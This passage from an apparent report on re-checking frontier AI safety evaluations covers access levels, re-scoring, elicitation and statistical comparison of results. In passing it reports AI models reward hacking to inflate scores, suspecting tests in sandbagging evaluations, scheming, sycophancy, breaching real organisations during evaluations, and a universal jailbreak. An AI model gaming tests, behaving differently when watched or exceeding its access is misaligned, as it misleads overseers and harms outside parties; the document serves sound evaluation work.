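| Capability | A big enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Re-evaluate the model fully |
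| Drift | A big enough change in the model's answers across a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

Providers could apply the component trigger now without measuring anything, because they know when they edit a system prompt or replace a filter. The trigger would produce many reports of trivial edits, and outsiders would struggle to spot a missing report. The list of components also omits the weights, so a provider wouldn't have to disclose fine-tuning that crossed neither of the other thresholds. Adding "any change to the weights" to the list would fix this.

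The other two triggers need numerical thresholds, and *Silent Updates* describes the ones it gives as illustrative. Choosing them would be difficult because test results vary by chance. If a model refuses 95% of the time on a set of 1,000 harmful prompts, and each answer is an independent draw, two tests of the same model could easily differ by almost 2 percentage points. With only 100 prompts, they could differ by about 6. The threshold has to be higher than this chance variation or unchanged models will set off the trigger, but then a real 1-point loss will go unnoticed. A provider could set a sensible threshold by repeatedly testing a model it knows hasn't changed. Outsiders can't be sure that a provider's model is staying the same, so they would have to rely on the provider's measurements.

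Small changes can also add up. If the limit is a 2-point drop and each of ten updates lowers the refusal rate by 1 point, no single update exceeds the limit, but the rate falls by 10 points overall. The provider should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully evaluated, which requires keeping that checkpoint.

A fixed set of prompts will miss some problems however carefully the provider sets the limit. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, 15 training runs made the model either less truthful or more misaligned, but only five did both, so checking only one property would often have missed damage to the other. New dangerous abilities are even harder to detect, because the provider can find them only by repeating most of the dangerous-capability tests that the trigger is meant to call for. *Silent Updates* itself warns that providers may train their models to do well on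 the chosen prompts, and suggests changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. The capability and drift triggers could help a provider decide when to look more closely, but they aren't precise enough yet for a regulator to treat a pass as proof that nothing important has changed.

### What one checkpoint reveals about another

A bad result on a descendant may be evidence about the original, depending on the claim and on how the developer trained the descendant. Suppose the model that solved 18 of 100 hacking exercises has a descendant that solves 26. If the developer trained it on security problems for months, both scores may be right. If the developer trained it for a few hours on customer-service emails, that can't have taught the model much about hacking. The original could probably have solved more than 18 with better elicitation, so the developer's claim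 is worth re-checking.

If a fine-tuned descendant has weak safeguards or behaves badly, that is weaker evidence against the original model. When the descendant answers more dangerous questions, the original's refusals may have been easy to damage but still effective in the version the developer tested. Similarly, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code but had not behaved that way before. Fragile refusals are still a serious problem for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model.

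A good safety result on a later fine-tuned version of a model doesn't show that the original was safe. The released Claude Opus 4 schemed less than the early snapshot in one of Apollo's settings, but that didn't make Apollo's first findings wrong. If somebody had stolen or deployed the snapshot, the later improvement wouldn't have made it any safer. A low capability score on the later version needs even more caution, since the fine-tuning may only have taught the model to refuse the task.

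Attributing a change in score to fine-tuning requires testing both checkpoints with the same setup, because published scores may come from different ones. In the hacking example, the outsider who got 26 from the descendant should also run the original checkpoint with the same harness, limits and grader. If the original now solves 25, the outsider's setup accounts for most of the gap between 26 and the developer's 18. If it solves 18 again, the later training is the likelier cause. The outsider should run both checkpoints several times, since either score could be partly luck.

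Finding out which part of the training caused a change takes more work. Researchers have to fine-tune another copy of the original on similar data without the suspect content, as Betley and colleagues did with secure code. Without that control, they may blame the suspect data for damage that any fine-tuning would have done. Intermediate checkpoints can narrow down when the change happened. If the developer has deleted the original, an outsider can still test whether the fine-tuned model is safe, but can't tell whether the later training caused the result.

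## Getting access and repeating the tests

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a preserved checkpoint of a closed model, and the terms of that permission determine which checks they can run. For example, evaluators who can only use the finished product can't find out what the model would do without its filters, and those who can't see the original transcripts can't check them for grading mistakes.

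### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Use of the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to the model, earlier checkpoints and helpful-only variants; read the model's reasoning; switch filters on and off | Brief assertions about the tests and any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
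| AL2 | Fine-tune the model; change how it picks tokens; see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity; test the filters separately | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues don't specify which access level an evaluator needs for replication, but their lists of what each level provides suggest an answer. AL1 provides the right checkpoint. AL2 adds the original sampling settings, the ability to change them and a description of the method, which may be enough to repeat a simple list of questions. When the model uses tools, the evaluator also needs to know how the harness builds prompts and manages the model's steps, which developers share only at AL3. AL3 doesn't explicitly include the harness's code or the test questions,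 so an evaluator should specifically ask for both.

The transcripts needed for re-scoring also come only with AL3, but this isn't a good reason to withhold them, because Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels. A developer could hand over AL3 records while giving only AL2 use of the model. The evaluator would get nearly everything replication requires, and the developer wouldn't have to expose the model's internal activity, which is the part of AL3 most useful to someone trying to copy the model's design.

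None of the levels includes continued access to a model after the developer replaces it, although Charnock and colleagues recognise that independent replication depends on such access.

### What evaluators have received

Most evaluators have had less access than AL1. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20 days, and no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's deeper methods on a closed model.

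Developers have understandable reasons to keep pre-release tests short. A long test can delay the launch, and if the developer keeps training the model during the test, the results may be for a version nobody will use. Neither problem arises with a preserved checkpoint of a model that is already on sale. Evaluators should therefore find it easier to get a month of access for a re-evaluation than for the original test, though the developer still has to provide staff and chips.

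The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January 2026 was API testing, a few internal documents, the model's reasoning, helpful-only variants, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Some evaluators who asked for the reasoning got only a fixed set of examples, not the reasoning behind each answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning in their evaluations since GPT-5.

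Government bodies have had better access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

Even with permission, evaluators can run into practical problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, these include very low request limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate completed work. Companies also often won't promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, and training on them could spoil them for testing later models. A re-evaluation agreement should therefore name the checkpoint, fix its settings for the whole test and forbid training on the questions.

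Access should also require secure containment of the model. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale for audits of whole companies. Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence others can place in an auditor's conclusion.

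| Level | Length | What the auditor does about test results | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Runs its own tests, mostly through an API | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Reruns a sample of the developer's tests; checks that the tested model is the one in service | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
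| AAL-3 | Several years | Follows training runs and releases as they happen; can examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Checks hardware and logs on the assumption that the company may cheat | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks |

Replication starts at AAL-2, where an auditor could conclude that it had "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". The auditor should choose which tests to rerun, because a developer choosing them could leave out the doubtful ones.

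When they published the scale, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take at least until 2027. They estimated, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Re-checking one disputed result should cost much less than an AAL-2 audit, because an AAL-2 auditor also interviews staff and studies how the company makes decisions.

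### Terms of service

An evaluator without a special agreement can buy access to the public API, but the provider's terms may forbid the test. *Silent Updates* counts six providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses about competing products that could be read as covering it. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, explicitly bans benchmarking.

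A university laboratory that measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests isn't building a competing product, and a court might well agree, but the provider can close the laboratory's account without going to court. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

*Silent Updates* also proposes a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. However, a provider that knows about a test could treat the evaluator's requests differently. Without a safe harbour, an evaluator is better off getting written permission before starting, especially if they expect an unwelcome result.

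### Payment, ties and control over publication

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if no money is involved. If the evaluator embarrasses the developer over one model, the developer may refuse access to the next.

Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough while the developer chooses its own auditor. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the developer, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. Auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Several members of the group work for evaluators, which would benefit from more auditing, but these rules would restrict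 evaluators as well.

They also want auditors to keep consulting separate from auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and checked work it had helped design. The same conflict could easily arise in AI safety, where a small number of specialists help developers write their tests. Someone who helped design or run the original test shouldn't lead its re-evaluation.

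Control over publication matters as much as payment, because evaluators' confidential contracts let developers influence when results come out and what they cover. Before the test starts, the evaluator should get a written right to publish the result, whatever it is. The developer can reasonably ask for time to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count a refusal of access without good reason against the developer, as financial auditors do. When a single result is disputed, a refusal leaves the claim unconfirmed but doesn't prove the developer wrong.

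In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes external auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a form of self-policing. An evaluator inside a company could easily look up old test records, but the pledges will help with re-evaluation only if these evaluators can also test old checkpoints and publish what they find.

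### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Two competing developers have already let each other test their models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each used the other's public API, with some of the filters relaxed. They published their results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's report. In the largest test, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with serious misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks, when the system prompt encouraged it. All the models except o3 were at times sycophantic, meaning too eager to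 agree with the user. Overall, o3 did at least as well as the Claude models. The report's opening summary includes o4-mini in this judgment, but the detailed findings describe it as worse in many respects.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following the system prompt when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests for it.

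Each company used tests it had built for its own models, so neither was repeating a test the other had published. This can distort a comparison. For example, OpenAI took some prompts from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and those prompts may miss different weaknesses in Claude. Anthropic couldn't use any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models.

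The ranking also depended on the method. Anthropic ran another test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose what to investigate, 50 times for each model, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. If two methods used by one company can give different results for o3, a difference between two companies' results is weak evidence that either made a mistake. The exchange was better suited to finding problems a developer had missed than to checking its published numbers.

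Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much coordination. They think publishing the test materials would help more people. Publishing them would also remove one of the main obstacles to replication, because outsiders could see exactly what the developer had asked the model.

### Writing down the claim

The evaluator should first write down the claim they are testing and the result that would refute it. Once they have access, they should start with the checks that need the fewest resources and change as little as possible at each step.

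The developer with a hundred hacking exercises made two claims. The first is that this checkpoint solved 18 of them in this harness. The second is that the model couldn't mount a serious attack unaided, which the developer took to mean that it would solve fewer than 20. Repeating the test in the same way can cast doubt on the first claim. To refute the second, the evaluator may have to give the model better tools or more time than the developer did.

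The evaluator might write that they will consider the broader claim refuted if the checkpoint solves an average of at least 20 exercises over ten runs, with up to ten times the original token budget. They should also decide how to count crashes, refusals and cheating. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering plans like this in advance, as many scientists do. Otherwise, an evaluator who tries five harnesses can report whichever score would attract the most attention.

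OpenAI's playbook also advises evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing. These include claims about capabilities, safeguards, and comparisons between models, which require running both checkpoints under the same conditions. The playbook leaves open how to test claims about a model's tendencies, such as how often it lies. For these, the evaluator should at least choose the situations in advance, because anyone can raise the rate of bad behaviour by picking more provocative ones.

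### Re-scoring the stored outputs

The evaluator should next re-score the retained samples, looking for grading mistakes.

OpenAI found many grading mistakes in its jailbreak test of the Claude models. The test used 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations, and an automatic grader. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that the grader's errors accounted for most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted help to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure.

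If the evaluator rereads only the failed answers, any corrections will raise the model's score, so the evaluator should read a sample of the passes too. Whoever reads the answers should mark each one before seeing its original grade.

In capability tests, some passes may come from reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring program. The results can depend heavily on how those passes are scored. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human. According to OpenAI, METR first got a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than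 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

It can be hard to decide what counts as cheating, particularly in hacking tests. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers left behind by accident hasn't shown that it can break into a server, but one that finds an administrator's password in a badly protected file has done what a real attacker would do. The evaluator should settle on a rule before reading the transcripts, because it's tempting to judge unwelcome results more strictly.

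Failures can also be misleading. A model may refuse an exercise it could have solved, or an exercise may be impossible because a file is missing. Suppose a reviewer finds that three of the model's 18 successes were reward hacking and that ten of its 82 failures were refusals. The confirmed score drops to 15, but the model never properly attempted 13 of the exercises. It might have solved none or all of them, so the score could be anything from 15 to 28. Because this range includes the threshold of 20, the evaluator would have to rerun those 13 exercises.

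### Running the developer's test again

To replicate a result, the evaluator confirms the checkpoint's identity, passes the replay check and then runs the developer's test with the original harness, limits and grader. A harness the evaluator already knows may be unfamiliar to the model, which can then fail for reasons unrelated to the test. Anthropic ran most of its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models in a text-only harness built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool but ending their turn without calling it. In a hacking test, mistakes like these would make a model look safer than it is.

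If the replication gives about the same score as the original test, the evaluator can start changing the setup, one element at a time. Imagine that they want to try a harness of their own and a token budget ten times larger, and that they get these scores:

| | Original budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's harness | 18 | 21 |
| Evaluator's harness | 19 | 29 |

An evaluator who ran only the last combination would know that the score had risen by 11, but not why. The other runs show that the larger budget alone adds three exercises, the new harness alone adds one, and using both together adds the remaining seven. This could happen if the evaluator's harness condenses the model's earlier work so that the model doesn't lose track during a long attempt, which helps only if the budget allows long attempts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's own practice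 attacks when the harness condensed earlier work.

Testing every combination of two changes takes a manageable four runs, but five changes would take 32. The evaluator can save time by testing each change separately and then all of them together. If the combined result is much higher than expected from the separate results, it's worth testing the pairs most likely to explain the difference.

Changes to the test need the same care. When METR added new tasks and moved its tests to different software, it re-evaluated the models under the new setup, so a difference between two scores was less likely to come from the change in software.

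### Trying harder than the developer did

A faithful replication repeats any weakness in the developer's elicitation. If the developer gave its model too little time, an evaluator who follows the same method will also get a score that is too low. The next step is to try to elicit better performance from the model.

The simplest way is to let the model work for longer. When the UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated computer networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. Results like these show what a model can do with a given budget, but not the most it can do. If the hacking developer's model was still improving when it ran out of tokens, a score of 18 is poor evidence that it can't reach 20.

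The cost of each attempt matters as well as the success rate. If a model breaks into a server in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it over repeated attempts.

An evaluator with AL2 access can also fine-tune the model, which sometimes draws out abilities that prompting misses. Results from a fine-tuned copy are good evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights, but weaker evidence of what customers could do if the provider doesn't let them fine-tune.

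OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to include at least one run with Codex, its coding agent. Evaluators should take the advice, since the developer probably knows the model best. But they shouldn't rely on it alone, because the developer may have missed something or prefer a lower score. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own methods.

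Tests of safeguards need strong attackers too. When the AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long tasks. A tester who typed a few clever prompts by hand could have missed how serious the weakness was. But a safeguard that fails only against an attack no realistic criminal could carry out may still be good enough for its purpose. The evaluator's plan should therefore describe the attacker, including their skill, time and money.

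Elicitation methods improve over time, which makes new results on preserved checkpoints harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator in 2028 uses a new harness to get a 2026 checkpoint to solve 30 exercises. The developer's broader claim was wrong, but the developer may have tested the model as well as anyone could in 2026. To find out whether the developer was careless, the evaluator should also run the checkpoint with the best methods available in 2026. Whether the developer was careless matters less for an open-weight model that people still use, because attackers can use the 2028 harness too.

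### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose. Either would make it look safer than it is.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reasons to think that high scores could lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of the samples from this condition, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

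The good scores are reassuring about those particular tests, but less so about what GPT-5.5 would do if it had a reason to underperform and didn't suspect a test. It may have answered honestly because it thought someone was watching. Apollo could report that the model suspected a test only because it had access to the model's reasoning. The 52% figure may still be an underestimate, since a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

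A re-evaluation can also disagree with the original test if the checkpoint recognises more often that it is being tested. This may happen if the evaluator rebuilds a practice company with obviously fake names and empty mailboxes. The evaluator should use the same grader to measure signs of awareness in both sets of transcripts, which is possible only if the developer kept the model's reasoning. If the signs appear in 10% of the original transcripts and 50% of the new ones, a fall in bad behaviour may come from the less convincing setup. In that case, the evaluator should make the setup more realistic and rerun the test before drawing any conclusion about the developer's result.

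## Deciding whether two results disagree

An outsider who repeats a safety test will almost never get exactly the developer's score, so the two sides need a way to tell a real disagreement from chance. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to investigate scores that differ substantially from the developer's. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts as substantial.

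### Is the gap more than chance?

In an invented example, a developer sends 400 harmful prompts to its finished product, and its grader finds 12 harmful answers (3.0%). An outside party runs the same prompts on the preserved checkpoint and preserved filters, marks the answers with its own grader and finds 26 (6.5%). The second rate is more than double the first, though some gap is normal because a model's answers vary from run to run.

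The standard error measures how far a result typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a failure rate *p* over *n* prompts it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.85 percentage points for the developer and 1.23 for the outsider. For the difference between them it is √(0.85² + 1.23²), or about 1.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 3.5-point gap, from about 0.6 to 6.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be very small or nearly twice the measured one.

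This calculation is unpaired, meaning that it uses only the two totals. When both sides used the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the results question by question:

| | Harmful in the outsider's run | Safe in the outsider's run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in the developer's run | 6 | 6 |
| Safe in the developer's run | 20 | 368 |

The two sides agree on 374 prompts, which give no evidence about whose rate is higher. The other 26 split 20 to 6. If the two runs differed only by chance, each of the 26 would be equally likely to fall either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.009 (the p-value of an exact McNemar test). The unpaired comparison gives a p-value of about 0.02.

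Pairing helps because some prompts are riskier than others. If failures had nothing to do with the prompt, fewer than one prompt would be expected to fail in both runs, but six did. The unpaired calculation treats the two sides as if each had drawn its own prompts and one might have drawn an easier set. Pairing removes that source of doubt:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

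The covariance is large when the same prompts tend to fail in both runs. Including it here cuts the standard error to about 1.3 points and narrows the interval to 1.0 to 6.0 points. The outsider can calculate the covariance only if the developer shares its verdict on each prompt.

### Finding the cause by swapping components

Even a p-value of 0.009 doesn't explain why the results differ. The easiest component to swap is the grader. If the developer's grader marks the outsider's transcripts and finds 18 failures instead of 26, variation in the model's answers can't explain the drop, because both graders read the same answers. If the outsider's grader called all eight disputed answers harmful and the developer's called them all safe, the two are probably following different rules.

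That leaves 18 failures against 12 when the same grader marks both runs. The unpaired 95% interval for the remaining 1.5-point gap is about −1.1 to 4.1. In the paired comparison, if all eight disputed answers came from the 20 prompts that failed only in the outsider's run, the split falls to 12 against 6, with a p-value of about 0.24. The remaining difference is within noise, so the dispute is about the grading rule. For instance, the two sides may disagree about whether a vague outline of a scam counts as harmful. They need something other than statistics to decide which rule is better.

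The outsider's grader should also mark the developer's transcripts. Suppose it finds 19 failures:

| | Developer's grader | Outsider's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's transcripts | 12 | 19 |
| Outsider's transcripts | 18 | 26 |

Changing the grader adds seven or eight failures in either set of transcripts. If the outsider's grader had found only 13 failures in the developer's transcripts, the change of grader would have mattered mainly in the outsider's run. That could happen if the model gave more borderline answers in that run, perhaps because the harness differed.

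A grader can also give the same reply different labels on different occasions, but this may matter less. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), one grader marked 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the paper's comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore have improved the measurements more than using a better grader.

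If the gap had remained after the change of grader, the evaluator would next check whether both sides had used the same prompts and compare results only on the shared ones, which needs no new run. The evaluator would then check the sampling settings, filters and harness, and finally the checkpoint if there was any doubt about which one the developer tested. The evaluator should keep the prompts the same throughout so that every comparison can be paired.

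*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI corrected its scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems it had created, after finding faults in two of the problems. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-marked the stored answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem after all. The other problem had a fault in its wording, so Epoch had to run the models again.

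### How many prompts a test needs

An evaluator can calculate the size of the test before running it. For an unpaired comparison of two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts each side needs is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Telling 3% from 6% takes about 745 prompts a side. Telling 3% from 4.5% takes more than 2,500, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. With 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.5 points, the test in the example could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.2 points or more.

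Miller's formula for paired comparisons replaces the part in square brackets with the variance of the paired difference. If half of the developer's failures also occur in the other run, about 515 shared prompts are enough to tell 3% from 6%. Many tests are much smaller. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

A test with no failures needs a different formula. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. So if a developer finds no harmful answers in 300 prompts, the true rate could still be about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. An outsider who finds two failures in the same 300 prompts hasn't contradicted the developer,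 since the difference between two failures and none could easily be chance.

The ordinary standard error is useless here because it comes out as zero, as if the developer were certain that the model never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that such error bars work for thousands of examples but not for small, specialised tests. Even with 400 prompts, the ordinary method can be inaccurate when failures are rare. For the developer's 12 failures, it gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.7%, while an exact calculation gives about 1.6% to 5.2%. If the developer's limit were 5%, the ordinary method would wrongly suggest that its result was safely below it.

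### Related prompts and repeated runs

The formulas above assume that the prompts are independent, but safety tests often include many wordings of one request. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding the covariance between questions in the same group. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

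With equal groups of *m* prompts and a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). If the 400 prompts were 40 requests in ten wordings each, and *ρ* were 0.3, the standard error of the paired difference would rise from 1.3 points to 2.4. The 95% interval would widen to include zero, running from −1.3 to 8.3 points. For less regular groups, software can estimate the interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that does this by repeatedly resampling whole groups.

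Whether the wider interval undermines the p-value of 0.009 depends on what the outsider wants to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation: which questions end up in the test (data noise) and which answer the model gives to each one (prediction noise). If the outsider asks whether anything differed between the two runs on these 400 prompts, only prediction noise matters, and the p-value still holds provided the model answers each prompt independently. If the outsider wants to know how big the gap would be on other harmful requests, the 400 prompts are only a sample, so data noise matters too and the wider interval is the right one. The outsider would therefore have good evidence that something differed between the runs, but only a rough estimate of its effect on harmful requests in general.

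Running each prompt several times reduces prediction noise. With *K* answers per question, Miller gives the variance of the average score as:

(data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *n*

In Miller's example, where the questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the data variance remains. The evaluator should average the scores for each prompt first, because ten answers to each of 400 prompts are not 4,000 independent results. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this can increase the variation between questions.

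Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions, so repeated runs can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant. With pairing and repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for refusals.

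Checking many results makes a false alarm more likely. If an outsider repeats 20 independent tests from a system card and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will differ significantly at the 5% level. The *evalci* program can correct for this by setting a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. The outsider should report all 20 results, not just the one that differed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two sets of scores, which is useful if a third body also runs the test.

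### Showing that two results agree

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two results agree. If the outsider had tried only 20 of the 400 prompts, it would probably have seen one or two failures and found no significant difference from the developer's result. Counting this as confirmation would reward evaluators for running small tests.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of agreement. The two sides first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and may say the results agree only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.

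The example fails this test with a 2-point margin, even when the developer's grader marks both runs. The paired difference is 1.5 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.2 to 3.2. The interval includes zero and extends past the margin, so the outsider can't conclude either that the runs differ or that they agree. The grading rule explains more than half of the original gap, and the rest may be chance. If the two setups are equivalent and get different verdicts on 4.5% of prompts, about 960 shared prompts would give an 80% chance of showing agreement within 2 points.

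The two sides have to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wants agreement could see an upper end of 3.2 points and pick a margin of 3.5. Kaplan uses a margin of 5 points but acknowledges that he didn't set it before taking the measurements. The margin should depend on the decision the result supports. If the developer reports 3% and its limit is 5%, the margin should be at most 2 points. In a very large test, a difference of 0.3 points could be statistically significant and still be well within the margin. The outsider should then report that the results differ slightly but agree for practical purposes.

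### How much careful laboratories differ

Chance in the model's answers explains only part of the normal variation between two evaluators' results. Even with the same instructions, evaluators may use different chips or interpret an unclear step differently. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model, with the same questions and grader, gave results up to about 3 points apart on different server instances. Repeating the test on one server would not have revealed this difference.

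Chemists and food scientists measure such variation with ISO 5725, a series of international standards. Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, explain its two main terms. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one operator repeats a test on identical samples in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method on identical samples, with their own operators and equipment. The variances add up:

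reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

Takeshita and Suzuki apply this to a study in which ten laboratories each tested for the bacterium *Listeria* five times. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and the other two detected it three times out of five. The repeatability variance was 0.060 and the between-laboratory variance was 0.016, so most of the variation came from repeating the test within a laboratory.

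ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) covers how to calculate limits from these variances and use them to check results. Two single results from one laboratory should differ by more than about 2.8 repeatability standard deviations only 5% of the time. For results from two laboratories, the limit is about 2.8 reproducibility standard deviations. The multiplier is 1.96 × √2, where the √2 accounts for chance variation in both results. Its closeness to the 1.96 + 0.84 in the sample-size formula is a coincidence.

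Suppose several laboratories had run the 400 prompts on one checkpoint, each building its own grader from the same written rule. If the repeatability standard deviation were 0.7 points and the between-laboratory standard deviation 1.2, the reproducibility standard deviation would be √(0.7² + 1.2²), or about 1.4, and the reproducibility limit about 3.9 points. The original gap of 3.5 points would be within that limit, and so unremarkable for two laboratories following the same instructions. The p-value of 0.009 would still be evidence that something differed between the runs.

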